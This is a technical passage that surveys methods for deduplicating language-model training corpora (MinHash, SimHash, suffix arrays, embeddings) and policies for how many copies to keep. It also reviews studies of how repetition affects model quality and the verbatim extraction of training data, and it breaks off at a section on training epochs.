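SimHash is an alternative that gives each text a single short fingerprint. It hashes each n-gram in the text and sets each bit of the fingerprint to the most common value at that position among the hashes, so similar texts get fingerprints that differ in few bits. The pipeline in *Institutional Books* (2026), which cleans the text of scanned books, computes 128-bit fingerprints of paragraphs and treats two as duplicates if they differ in at most 5 bits.

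The search finds pairs of paragraphs whose fingerprints differ in at most five bits by splitting each fingerprint into six bands. Five differing bits can fall in at most five bands, so at least one band is identical and the search can't miss the pair. It can still miss similar paragraphs whose fingerprints differ in six or more bits.

### Checking matches and forming clusters

Candidate pairs include false matches, so most pipelines check each pair before deleting anything. The check that needs the least compute compares the full signatures. The pipeline in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) treats a pair as duplicates if the estimated similarity is above 0.8. SomaliWeb v1 computes the exact Jaccard similarity from the text, so the extra false matches from its loose banding don't lead to deletions. The whole step removed 113,896 of that corpus's 1,077,804 documents, or 10.6%.

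Jaccard similarity ignores the order of the n-grams and how often each occurs, so two pages can score highly although one lists the same items in a different order. Lee and colleagues therefore added a check on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens that turns one text into the other. They convert it to a similarity between 0 and 1:

EditSim(x, y) = 1 − EditDistance(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|)

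Here |x| and |y| are the lengths of the two texts in tokens. Replacing two words in a ten-word sentence gives an edit similarity of 0.8, if each word is one token. Lee and colleagues counted two documents as duplicates only if both their Jaccard and edit similarities exceeded 0.8. Two documents in C4 that only just met this threshold were advertisements for parking, one near a restaurant called Pop Tacos and the other near one called Il Sole.

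The time to compute the edit distance between two documents grows with the product of their lengths. A pair of 1,000-token pages takes about a million steps, and a pair of 100,000-token books takes about ten billion. Pipelines therefore compute it only for candidate pairs, and some skip it for very long documents.

#### How chains join unlike documents

The program next groups the matching documents into clusters. Two documents go in the same cluster if they match each other or are linked by a chain of matches. Many pipelines then keep one document per cluster.

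Clustering documents through chains of matches can group documents that have little in common. If A matches B and B matches C, all three are in one cluster even if A and C don't match. With a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, A and C must have a similarity of at least 0.6, but the guaranteed minimum drops by 0.2 with each further link and reaches zero when the chain has five links.

For example, if a staff page has 100 n-grams and ten of them change every year, each version has a similarity of 90/110, or 0.82, to the one before, so all the versions form one chain. After ten years the page may share no n-grams with the original, but a pipeline that keeps one document per cluster would still delete at least one of the two. Many of the small clusters in K2-V2 contain pages like this.

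Boilerplate creates larger chains, since a common disclaimer can connect thousands of short pages. To break them up, the Olmo developers recheck each cluster. In clusters of fewer than 500 documents, they compute the exact Jaccard similarity of every pair, using token 3-grams instead of the first search's 5-grams, and form new clusters from the results. Larger clusters contain too many pairs for that, so they run MinHash again with 200 bands of 31 hashes, which matches only about 18% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8 but nearly all pairs at 0.9.

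Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by not building clusters across bands. PUFFER groups the documents that share a key in one band, keeps the first in each group and marks the others for deletion. This also limits the memory it needs.

#### What MinHash misses

MinHash compares whole documents, so it misses a passage copied into otherwise different texts. If two 2,000-token articles share a 500-token passage and nothing else, their Jaccard similarity on 5-grams is about 0.14. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch them would also delete much text that occurs only once.

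Overlap of this kind remained in the Polish corpus after deduplication with MinHash. The developers found little repetition and deleted 418 documents, or 0.225% of the text. They then sampled 2,944 documents for validation and measured containment, the share of one document's text that also occurs elsewhere. About 6% of the sampled documents had at least half of their text in the training text.

Huang measured missed duplicates directly, using 1,500 artificial documents that included copies with deletions and changes. MinHash with ordinary LSH found only 54% of the planted duplicates, and the Bloom-filter version found 53%. Almost everything both methods flagged was a real duplicate.

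Splitting the corpus also causes the search to miss duplicates. The Olmo developers divided their documents into 32 shards and ran MinHash separately on each. If they assigned documents to shards at random, two near-duplicates had a 1 in 32 chance of being in the same shard, and the search could not find pairs split across shards. Large clusters of duplicates are less affected because many of their members share a shard.

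### Suffix arrays for repeated passages

A suffix array finds passages that occur more than once word for word, wherever they start and whatever surrounds them. A suffix of a text is everything from a given position to the end. The program lists the suffixes in alphabetical order and stores only their starting positions. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with the word "banana", which has six suffixes:

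| Sorted suffix | Starting position | Opening shared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | – |
| ana | 4 | a |
| anana | 2 | ana |
| banana | 1 | none |
| na | 5 | none |
| nana | 3 | na |

The suffix array is the middle column, 6 4 2 1 5 3. If a passage occurs twice, two suffixes begin with it, one at each occurrence. Alphabetical order puts them together, because any suffix sorted between them must begin with the same passage. The program therefore only has to compare each suffix with its neighbour. With a minimum length of three letters, it would find only "ana", at positions 2 and 4.

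For a corpus, the program joins all the documents into one long sequence and sorts its suffixes in the same way. Lee and colleagues looked for repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. To choose that length, they plotted how likely a passage of a given length was to have an identical copy elsewhere in the dataset. Matches shorter than 10 tokens were common, and the curve bent at about 10. They then inspected matches of 25 tokens by hand, found no coincidental ones, and doubled the length for a large margin of safety. As a result, shorter copied passages remain in the corpus.

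The suffix array for C4, which has 350 GB of text, took up 1.5 TB. Lee and colleagues built it in under 12 hours, or about 1,000 CPU-hours, on one machine with 96 processor cores and 768 GB of memory. Finding and removing the repeats then took less than an hour. The array can stay on disk, but the text has to fit in memory.

Developers usually run suffix-array deduplication after MinHash so that it has less data to process. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that MinHash shrank the data for the suffix array by nearly 40%. Of the documents that MinHash removed from C4, 77% also had at least one exact 50-token match. The suffix array would have missed the other 23%. For example, if two 1,000-word pages differ in every fiftieth word, they share no 50-word run, but their Jaccard similarity on 5-grams is still about 0.82.

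The Olmo developers loosened the exact-match rule slightly. They look for repeated runs of at least 500 bytes, roughly 100 tokens of English. If a span begins and ends with repeated runs, and the runs cover at least 80% of it, they remove the whole span, including the short unique fragments inside. This step removed 14% of the text that had survived hashing and MinHash.

#### Copies in separate shards

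Most corpora are too large for one suffix array, so developers build a separate one for each shard and miss duplicates that fall in different shards. Wang and colleagues calculated that if C copies of a passage are spread randomly over N shards, the probability that a given copy has no other copy in its shard is (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1). With the 57 shards that Olmo 3 reports, the search misses 98% of passages with two copies, 85% of the copies of a passage that occurs ten times, and 17% of the copies of one that occurs 100 times. Sharded suffix arrays therefore work well on boilerplate but miss nearly all text that occurs only two or three times.

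Wang and colleagues split documents at paragraph, line and sentence boundaries, hash each segment and count the hashes across the whole corpus. The method scales to large corpora because many machines can share the counting, but it misses repeats that cross a boundary or occupy only part of a segment.

In one corpus, after a global MinHash pass, only 54.2% of the remaining text was in lines that occurred once, and 11.1% was in lines that occurred more than 20 times. The frequent lines were mostly page templates, navigation menus and licence notices. Lines that occurred a few times were more varied and included ordinary paragraphs and quotations.

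### Embeddings for similar meaning

Methods that compare wording miss paraphrases. To find these, developers use an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The encoder is trained to give texts with similar meanings embeddings that point in similar directions. A program then computes the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the texts are unrelated, and counts the texts as duplicates if the cosine exceeds a threshold.

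Finding duplicates by comparing embeddings takes more computation than hashing because a neural network has to process every document. Comparing all pairs of embeddings is too slow for a large corpus, so programs use approximate search, which finds most but not always all of the nearest embeddings. CuratorKIT saves its embeddings between runs so that it can reject texts in later batches that resemble ones it has already accepted.

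The meaning of a similarity threshold depends on the encoder. A cosine similarity of 0.92 may indicate a close paraphrase with one encoder but only a shared topic with another. Two mathematics problems that differ only in their numbers, or two hotel descriptions in the same style, can have very similar embeddings without being copies. Because each embedding represents a whole document, a copied paragraph in a long page barely changes it, so embeddings cannot replace a suffix array for finding copied passages. Finding translations also requires an encoder trained on several languages.

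### Three current pipelines

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a pipeline that applies exact hashing, then MinHash, then edit distance. Reflection parsed 245 billion web pages and removed exact copies using MD5, a 128-bit hash, which left 97 billion documents. A classifier sorted these into mathematics, code, science, other English text and non-English text, and Reflection removed near-duplicates within each group. MinHash on token n-grams finds candidate pairs, and an edit-distance check accepts or rejects them. The pipeline sometimes skips that check for very long documents and highly repetitive clusters.

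Outside the non-English group, the near-duplicate step cut the text by 52.6%, from 111.0 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion. The share removed ranged from 36.0% for mathematics to 53.4% for general English. Reflection designed the pipeline to be fast and to miss few duplicates, and accepted that it would delete some documents by mistake. The Beam report gives no similarity threshold, so readers can't judge how many documents it deleted wrongly.

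K2-V2 removes exact duplicates with Bloom filters, then near-duplicates with MinHash. The exact step removed 17.7% of the documents. For MinHash, the K2 Team computed signatures with 128 hash functions from the 13-grams of the normalised text and grouped matching documents into clusters. They did not report how many documents this step removed, but the web part of the finished corpus has about 6.4 billion documents, compared with 40.21 billion of all kinds after the exact step. Since deduplication came last in the web pipeline, MinHash probably removed more than four-fifths of the remaining documents, including any exact copies from different snapshots.

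For MobileLLM-R2, Zhao and colleagues removed exact copies by hash and then compared embeddings from an existing sentence encoder, with a cosine threshold of 0.92. The two steps together removed 11.6% of tokens, and the share removed by the embedding step is unknown. The figure is low partly because other developers had already cleaned many of the sources. More than half of the final training mixture came from web text the Olmo developers had put through all three of their steps. The MobileLLM-R2 pipeline has no step for repeated passages, so a paragraph quoted on several otherwise different pages would remain unless an earlier developer had removed it.

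These percentages aren't comparable across pipelines because they measure different things. Beam's is a share of tokens in raw web text, K2-V2's is a share of documents, and MobileLLM-R2's describes a pool of sources that were already fairly clean. Anyone judging a corpus needs to know the unit of comparison, the threshold, and whether the search covered the whole corpus or only shards. After finding the duplicates, the developer must decide how many copies to keep.

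### What each method catches and misses

| Method | Unit | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the normalised text | Whole document | Exact copies, and copies that differ only in what normalising removes | Copies with any other difference |
| Bloom filter | Whole document or paragraph | The same copies as hashing, in less memory | The same as hashing; it also deletes a few texts that have no copy |
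| MinHash with bands | Whole document | Filled-in templates, edited versions and reposts with a new header | Copied passages in otherwise different documents, many short texts, paraphrases, and some pairs near the threshold |
| SimHash | Document or paragraph | Lightly altered copies | Copies with heavier edits, and paraphrases |
| Hash of segments | Sentence, line or paragraph | Boilerplate anywhere in the corpus, however rarely it occurs | Repeats that cross a boundary or fill only part of a segment |
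| Suffix array | Any passage above a minimum length, such as 50 tokens | Word-for-word passages, wherever they start | Shorter passages, passages with frequent small changes, and copies in other shards |
| Embeddings | Whole document | Paraphrases, and translations if the encoder covers both languages | Copied passages inside longer documents, and pairs that the encoder places too far apart |

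## Which copies to delete

If a search finds ten copies of a passage, the developer can delete nine, delete all ten, or keep several. Most near-duplicate pipelines keep one. The choice affects how often the model will copy the passage and how much it learns from the rest of the corpus.

| Policy | What remains of ten copies | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one copy | One | Removes nearly all repetition and loses no distinct text | A widely reposted article ends up with the same weight as an advertisement |
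| Keep several copies | For example, three | Widely copied text keeps some extra weight | The model copies the passage more often |
| Keep only unique text | None | Removes boilerplate completely | The passage disappears from the corpus |
| Lower the weight of each copy | Ten, each with less effect on the model | The model still trains on every variant | Can save little or no computation |
| Keep one copy, then repeat chosen text | As many as the developer decides | The developer can favour good text | Copying rises again |

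*SoftDedup* (2024) proposes giving a document less weight the more common its text is, instead of deleting copies, because deletion may discard valuable data and ignores how redundant a document is. After deletion, a page with one near-copy and a page with ten thousand both end up as a single document. A developer can apply the weights to the loss, so that common documents change the model's parameters less, or to the probability of sampling each document. Weighting the loss saves no computation, because the model still processes every copy.

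### How shards decide by accident

When developers build a separate suffix array for each shard, the number of shards affects how many copies of a repeated passage survive. Wang and colleagues calculated the surviving share as (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1), assuming that each of the C copies lands at random in one of N shards and that the program deletes every copy with a match in its own shard.

A given copy survives only if all C − 1 other copies land outside its shard. Each does so with probability 1 − 1/N, so the expected share of copies that survive is (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1). Multiplying this share by C gives the expected number of survivors. With 20 shards and ten copies, the share is 0.95^9, or 63%, so about six copies remain. With 100 copies, the share is 0.95^99, or 0.6%, so fewer than one copy remains on average, and about half of such passages disappear from the corpus.

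Some programs may instead keep one copy in each shard that contains any. If C copies are assigned independently and uniformly at random to N shards, the expected number that remain is N(1 − (1 − 1/N)^C). The table compares the two rules for 20 shards.

| Copies in the corpus | Left if a shard deletes all matching copies | Left if each shard keeps one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
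| 20 | 7.5 | 12.8 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 19.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 20.0 |

Two developers could both report "suffix arrays over 20 shards" and get different results for a common licence notice. Deleting every copy of text repeated within a shard could leave none, while keeping one copy per shard could leave 20. Under both rules, most copies of text that appears two to ten times survive.

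Kandpal and colleagues found that verbatim copying rose roughly with the cube of the number of copies in the training data. At that rate, for a passage with ten copies, deleting all matches within 20 shards would reduce copying only to about 30% of its former rate, while deleting all but one copy would reduce it to 0.1%.

The formula assumes that documents are assigned to shards at random. If a developer groups them by website instead, a site's repeated notices are all in the same shard and the search finds them all.

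Running MinHash separately on each shard of a corpus leaves many copies behind. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports a MinHash search over a whole corpus of 2.0 billion documents that had already been deduplicated in 16 shards with MinHash and suffix arrays. This second search would have removed another 45% of the documents.

### Setting the number of copies by frequency and length

Wang and colleagues noticed that the accidental pattern was partly desirable. Deleting matches within shards removes most copies of templates and notices, which recur often, but keeps most copies of the ordinary paragraphs and quotations that recur only a few times. They therefore turned the formula into a deliberate rule that counts copies across the whole corpus and uses N to set how strictly it deletes.

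The rule also keeps fewer copies of long segments, since short phrases are more likely to recur independently. If g is the expected number of survivors from the sharding formula and L is the length of the segment in characters, the number of copies to keep is

T = 1 + (g − 1) × max(0, 1 − L/512), rounded up

Wang and colleagues set N to 33⅓, which gives these results:

| Copies in the corpus | Kept, 50 characters | Kept, 250 characters | Kept, 512 characters or more |
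|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 33 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To avoid leaving many small gaps in documents, the program deletes neighbouring segments only if together they total at least 100 characters. More copies can therefore remain than the table shows.

To test the rule, Wang and colleagues processed FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, in several ways. For each version, they trained a model on 295 billion tokens and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks.

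| Processing | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| MinHash on whole documents | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each repeated segment | 0.80 trillion | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then suffix arrays in shards | 0.94 trillion | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then the rule | 0.91 trillion | 52.90 |
| The rule alone | – | 52.92 |

The rule beat sharded suffix arrays by about 0.1 points, too small a difference to show that it is better. It beat keeping one copy by 0.76 points, and more than half of that gap comes from Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, where the rule scored 28.14 and keeping one copy scored 24.32. This may mean that a few repeats help a model retain facts. However, keeping one copy did better on two of the other benchmarks.

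Developers must also decide whether to cut a repeated passage out of a document or mask it, which leaves the passage in place but excludes it from the loss. In small tests reported in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, masking consistently gave worse models than cutting.

### What repetition does to model quality

Lee and colleagues measured quality by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Models trained on deduplicated data had perplexity no worse than those trained on the original data, and in some cases up to 10% lower. Each epoch also used fewer tokens because the deduplicated corpus was smaller.

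Controlled experiments have found that the harm depends on how concentrated the repetition is. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reported that, in one case, repeating 0.1% of the corpus 100 times raised the loss of a model with 800 million parameters to that of a model half its size. The repetition disproportionately damaged induction heads, the parts of a model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

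Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters, with 10% of the training tokens coming from repeated documents. They varied only how many times each document recurred, from a few repeats of a large pool to thousands of repeats of a small one. Loss on held-out text was highest at intermediate repeat counts. For the largest model, it peaked at about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens.

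The worst repeat counts raised the loss by 1.0% to 4.2%. Even a small reduction in loss takes a lot of extra computation, so for the largest model the increase was equivalent to wasting a third of its training. The estimate of a third relies on a curve fitted to six models, and Chudnovsky and colleagues consider the peak at intermediate counts the more reliable finding.

The number of repeats that did the most damage fell almost in inverse proportion to model size, from about 1,400 for the smallest model to 155 for the largest. Extrapolating this trend gives about seven repeats for a model with 8 billion parameters. This is at most a rough guide, since the same formula gives fewer than one repeat for still larger models.

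Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, found that limited data hurt larger models more. They sampled training documents at random, with replacement, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million distinct documents, so small pools produced many repeats. They trained models in the same size range on these samples and compared them with models trained on almost entirely fresh text. Small models did about as well as expected even with small pools, but the loss penalty rose quickly with model size.

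More frequent repetition explains part of this. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest drew about ten times as many documents from the same pool as the smallest and trained on each one about ten times as often. Kazdan and colleagues also propose that better models learn less from a text that has the same meaning as one they have already trained on. To test this, they compared the parameter updates caused by a document and by its translation. In weak models, the two updates were often no more alike than those from unrelated English documents, but in stronger models they were consistently more alike.

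They express the effect as the number of independent documents that a stream is worth:

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents in the stream, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the updates are from two versions of the same meaning. For example, if ten million documents express one million meanings, they are equivalent to about 5 million independent documents for a model with a ρ of 0.1, and 1.7 million for one with a ρ of 0.5.

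If this is right, a corpus that is clean enough for a small test model may be too repetitive for the full-sized one. But the evidence is indirect, because the training runs used exact repeats as a stand-in for semantic duplicates, and Kazdan and colleagues couldn't afford to train models with billions of parameters.

### Useful text is often repeated

People copy and preserve text they value, so a high copy count can also be a sign of quality. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found this when they built a corpus from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. They ran MinHash across all the snapshots, starting with the newest, and kept one document from each cluster of near-duplicates. This cut about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a sample of the result scored little better than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated.

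Deduplicating across snapshots removed 90% of the data from a 2013 snapshot. A model trained on the remaining 10% did worse than one trained on a separately deduplicated version of the removed text. The remaining text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Pages that had stayed online for years also appeared in newer snapshots, so the process had deleted them from the 2013 one.

Deduplicating across all snapshots kept a copy of each good page from a later snapshot, but gave it the same weight as an advertising page that had appeared only once. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each snapshot separately, they kept 20 trillion tokens and the model trained on them scored higher. They suggest that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing duplicates from clusters of fewer than about 100 can make the model worse.

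The FineWeb team also tried lighter methods that worked across all snapshots, including keeping one copy of each repeated line. None beat deduplicating each snapshot separately. This is consistent with the fall in scores that Wang and colleagues saw after applying MinHash to FineWeb-Edu, which comes from the same corpus.

Keeping a copy from every snapshot makes verbatim copying more likely. A page that stayed online throughout could occur 96 times, and Carlini and colleagues found that a model with 2.7 billion parameters could complete about half of the sequences that occurred 100 times. This policy gave Penedo and colleagues their best scores, but it is a poor choice for a developer mainly concerned with extraction.

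Deletion can also remove attribution. Copyright and licence notices are among the most repeated passages on the web, so a program that cuts repeated passages may delete the notice and leave the work it covers. Whole-document deduplication can do the same if it keeps a repost without the author's name. The Olmo developers keep the most recently crawled version of each document, as *Olmo 3* describes. This favours corrected pages but may also favour a later repost over the original.

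### Source code

Source code is hard to deduplicate because successive versions of a file are almost identical, yet the small differences between them may be what a developer wants the model to learn. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, measured the repetition in 25 mature projects and in a random sample of 306 public repositories, each of which holds a project's files and a record of every change to them. The full history held 19 times as much text as the current code in a typical repository from the random sample, and 89 times as much in a typical mature project.

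Exact matching removed almost none of this because every version differs somewhere. Chopra then ran the MinHash script that the BigCode project released with its own code corpora. At a similarity threshold of 0.7, the script reduced both typical repositories and mature projects to about twice the size of their current code. At 0.9, typical repositories still held 4.4 times the current code and mature projects 5.8 times.

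The script keeps whichever version in a cluster comes first in its input, regardless of date. With versions in an arbitrary order, it kept the current version of only 52% of files in the typical repositories and 40% in the mature ones. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest raised this to 94% in both groups and added text equal to 0.1 to 0.2 times the current code. Older versions may lack bug fixes and use outdated interfaces, so Chopra recommends keeping the newest. He trained no models, so the effect on models' coding ability is unknown.

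A developer who wants a model to learn how programmers change code needs to keep successive versions of a file separate. These versions mostly repeat the same lines, since only 8.7% of the bytes in a changed file were new in the typical repository. The developers of StarCoder, an open code model, reduced this repetition by usually training on a window of up to 32 lines around each change.

There is less disagreement about repeated passages within code. Wang and colleagues also applied their rule to web pages containing code, without splitting code blocks, and removed 10.6% of the tokens. The average score on five benchmarks, four of them for coding, rose from 37.98 to 41.40. They compared the rule only with no deduplication, so the result doesn't show how many copies of code to keep.

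### Planned repeats and extra epochs

Some developers reduce every document to one copy and then decide how often to repeat it, a practice called upsampling. The K2 Team argues in *K2-V2* that global deduplication makes repetition "a design choice, not an accident". It treats the number of years a document stays online as a simple sign of quality. Since copy counts are only an indirect sign, the team used a few fixed levels for web documents:

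| Copies found | Times the document enters training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 5 | 3 |
| 6 to 100 | 5 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 8 |
| More than 1,000 | 10 |

This sharply reduces the most common templates, but a page that occurred twice now enters training three times. Web documents that had duplicates make up 37% of the final training mixture, compared with 20% for those that occurred once. The mixture also repeats original wording by including versions of many web pages with generated questions and answers added at the end, and three arrangements of the same code.

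*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web corpus, calls this kind of upsampling rehydration. It deduplicates before filtering for quality, then uses the rate at which the filters reject documents from clusters of each size to set how often to repeat each document, up to ten times. Deduplication alone helped some languages much more than others, but rehydration also helped those that had gained little. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, gives more weight to documents from larger clusters but caps that weight for very large ones, which usually contain spam or boilerplate.

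Extra epochs repeat everything, including text that occurs only once in the corpus. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite earlier work that found almost no loss in model quality from about four epochs over a whole corpus. However, Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled verbatim copying.

The two kinds of repetition multiply, so a model trains 40 times on a document that a developer repeats ten times in each of four epochs. If the 2022 measurements apply, the tenfold repetition raises copying about a thousandfold and the extra epochs about ninefold, so the model would copy the document roughly 9,000 times as often as if it had trained on it once. The repeats may not be visible in the stored corpus, because *Fine PT-PT Web* and similar datasets keep one copy of each document and record the number of repeats as metadata. To judge the risk, an auditor needs the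 sampling weights and the number of epochs as well as the text.

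## How much deduplication reduces extraction

The main experiments comparing models trained with and without deduplication date from 2021 to 2023, and their results seem to conflict. Models trained on a deduplicated version of the C4 web corpus copied 6 to 21 times less text when they generated freely. Models trained on a deduplicated version of The Pile, which mixes books, web pages and code, copied almost as much as models trained on the original.

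### Three models trained on C4

Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models for about two epochs each. They trained the first on C4 as released. For the second, they removed near-duplicate documents from C4 with MinHash and an edit-distance check, which shrank the corpus by 3.9%. For the third, they used a suffix array to remove repeated passages of at least 50 tokens.

Each model then generated 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens without a prompt, choosing at random among the 50 most likely tokens at each step. The table gives the share of generated tokens that were part of a run of 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data.

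| Training corpus | Copied after one epoch | Copied after two epochs | Reduction after one epoch | Reduction after two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% | – | – |
| Without near-duplicate documents | 0.189% | 0.264% | 10 times | 6 times |
| Without repeated passages | 0.138% | 0.168% | 14 times | 9 times |

A rate of 1.926% is enough for one copied 50-token passage in every five full-length texts, while 0.138% is enough for one in about every 70.

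The reduction shrank in the second epoch because copying rose in both deduplicated models and fell in the original one. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance, but a tenfold gap is unlikely to be.

Lee and colleagues also prompted each model with the first 32 tokens of a document and counted how often its continuation had an edit similarity above 0.8 with the real one, which allows about one token in five to differ. When the prompt came from a training document with near-duplicates, the model trained on the original C4 reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time. The models trained on deduplicated data also reproduced continuations more often for these documents than for documents without near-duplicates. Lee and colleagues suggest that removing this tendency entirely may take stricter deduplication. Part of the difference may also arise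 because repeated pages are often templates, which are easy to continue.

### Distinct passages and membership inference

Kandpal and colleagues generated a million texts of 256 tokens from each of two of these models, the original and the one trained without repeated passages. In these texts they counted distinct 400-character passages from the training data. They chose that length because the suffix-array step had left repeats shorter than 50 tokens in place. The original model produced 1,427,212 of these passages, or 0.14% of all those in its corpus. The deduplicated model produced 68,090, or 0.007%, 21 times fewer.

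Each passage counts once here, however often the model produces it, so the reduction in Lee and colleagues' test didn't come only from losing a few advertisements that the original model kept repeating.

Someone trying to recover training data also has to tell which generated texts are copies. Kandpal and colleagues tested three membership inference scores on 25,000 copied and 25,000 new passages generated by each model. Each score compares the model's perplexity on a text with an estimate of how predictable the text is in general. The table gives the accuracy of each score on the scale used for the Hubble models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

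| Estimate of how predictable the text is | Original C4 | C4 without repeated passages |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text after compression | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| The same model's perplexity on the text in lower case | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Another model's perplexity on the text | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Deduplication made two of the scores much less accurate but hardly affected the one that uses a second model. Kandpal and colleagues note that the passages copied by the model trained on deduplicated data differ from those copied by the model trained on the original data. The few it still copies may be unusual in a way that makes them easier to recognise.

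They also measured how accuracy varied with the number of copies of a passage, using a model of 345 million parameters trained on OpenWebText. All three scores did little better than guessing on passages that occurred once, while the best score reached 0.90 on heavily repeated passages. At a threshold that falsely flagged only one new passage in 1,000, the best score identified 60% of heavily repeated passages and 10% of those that occurred once.

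About one in 1,000 generated passages of 100 characters was copied from the training data. At that rate, an attacker using a score that identifies 60% of copies would get fewer than two false alarms for each copy found. If copies were 20 times rarer, the attacker would get about 33. Deduplication can therefore protect training text by making copies rarer, even where the score stays accurate.

### Prompting the C4 models with training text

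Carlini and colleagues prompted all three C4 models with the openings of training passages, as they had done with GPT-Neo. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, the original model completed 3.6% and the model trained without repeated passages completed 1.2%.

The threefold reduction is well established statistically, but it is much smaller than the reductions in unprompted text. Deduplication reduced extraction only for passages with up to about 100 copies. Passages that had occurred at least 408 times were easier to extract than those in any group with fewer copies.

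Carlini and colleagues attribute this to imperfect deduplication, since any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes misses some repeats. Suffix-array deduplication, for example, misses templates in which a name or price changes every 30 tokens.

Lee and colleagues write that the step that removes repeated passages took a shared passage out of one of the two documents, but Carlini and colleagues write that it deleted any 50-token string that occurred more than once. If it deleted every copy, the passages that the model still completed must come from altered copies or from text that is easy to predict.

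Carlini and colleagues also tested OPT, a family of models trained on a deduplicated corpus that overlaps with The Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters completed a smaller share of Pile passages than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million. This is weak evidence that deduplication reduces extraction, because the OPT corpus also left out parts of The Pile and added other sources. The OPT models may never have trained on many of the test passages.

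### The Pythia models

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on The Pile. They then trained the same eight sizes on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed, using MinHash with a similarity threshold of 0.87, which cut the corpus from 334 billion tokens to 207 billion. They trained every model on about 300 billion tokens, which is 0.9 epochs of the original corpus or 1.45 epochs of the deduplicated one.

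Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured copying in models trained on the original data and on deduplicated data. They prompted each model with the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether greedy decoding gave the next 32. One 12-billion-parameter model completed 1.62% of its sequences, or about 2.4 million of 146 million. The deduplicated models completed a slightly smaller share than the originals, but they can still reproduce many sequences. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), a study of how to suppress copying, drew 20,000 memorised sequences from each of two deduplicated models.

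Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, generated a billion tokens from each of four Pythia models without prompting them with the openings of training passages. They counted 50-token passages that matched the training data, then estimated how many distinct ones each model would produce if sampling continued.

| Model | Share of output copied | Distinct passages found | Estimated total |
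|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, original | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4.37 million |
| 1.4 billion parameters, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4.15 million |
| 6.9 billion parameters, original | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6.76 million |
| 6.9 billion parameters, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6.76 million |

The share of output copied from training data was 28% higher for the smaller deduplicated model than for its original, and 9% higher for the larger one. The estimated total amount of extractable text was 5% lower for the smaller model and unchanged for the larger. Nasr and colleagues concluded that deduplicating The Pile had reduced the total only slightly because the method was too coarse. They did not explain why the share of copied output rose, and called for more research.

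Even the 5% fall may not be real, because the estimated totals are lower bounds and can be far too low. For a GPT-Neo model of 6 billion parameters, the estimate was 3.6 million passages, but Nasr and colleagues found more than 30 million when they generated 500 times as much text.

### Why the C4 and Pythia results differ

The experiments differ in whether the developers removed duplicate documents or passages, how many epochs they trained the models for, what the researchers counted, and whether they prompted the models with training text.

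#### Documents or passages

On C4, removing whole near-duplicate documents cut copying tenfold after one epoch of training and sixfold after two. The resulting model copied only about 1.4 to 1.6 times as much as one trained without repeated passages.

The amount of repetition left after document-level removal depends on the corpus. C4's builders had already deleted code, and much of the remaining repetition was in template pages, which MinHash removes whole. The Pile contains a lot of source code, and many files begin with the same licence followed by different code. MinHash keeps these files because it compares whole documents.

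Carlini and colleagues found that most of the Pile passages that all four GPT-Neo models could complete from memory were code snippets or widely repeated text such as open-source licences. Removing the sources that The Pile's builders had repeated on purpose would account for part of the 38% reduction in tokens but would not affect the licences inside the remaining files.

This is probably the main reason for the small effect in Pythia, and it agrees with Nasr and colleagues' conclusion. Removing the repeated passages from The Pile and retraining the Pythia models would test it directly, but no one seems to have published such a test.

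#### Number of epochs

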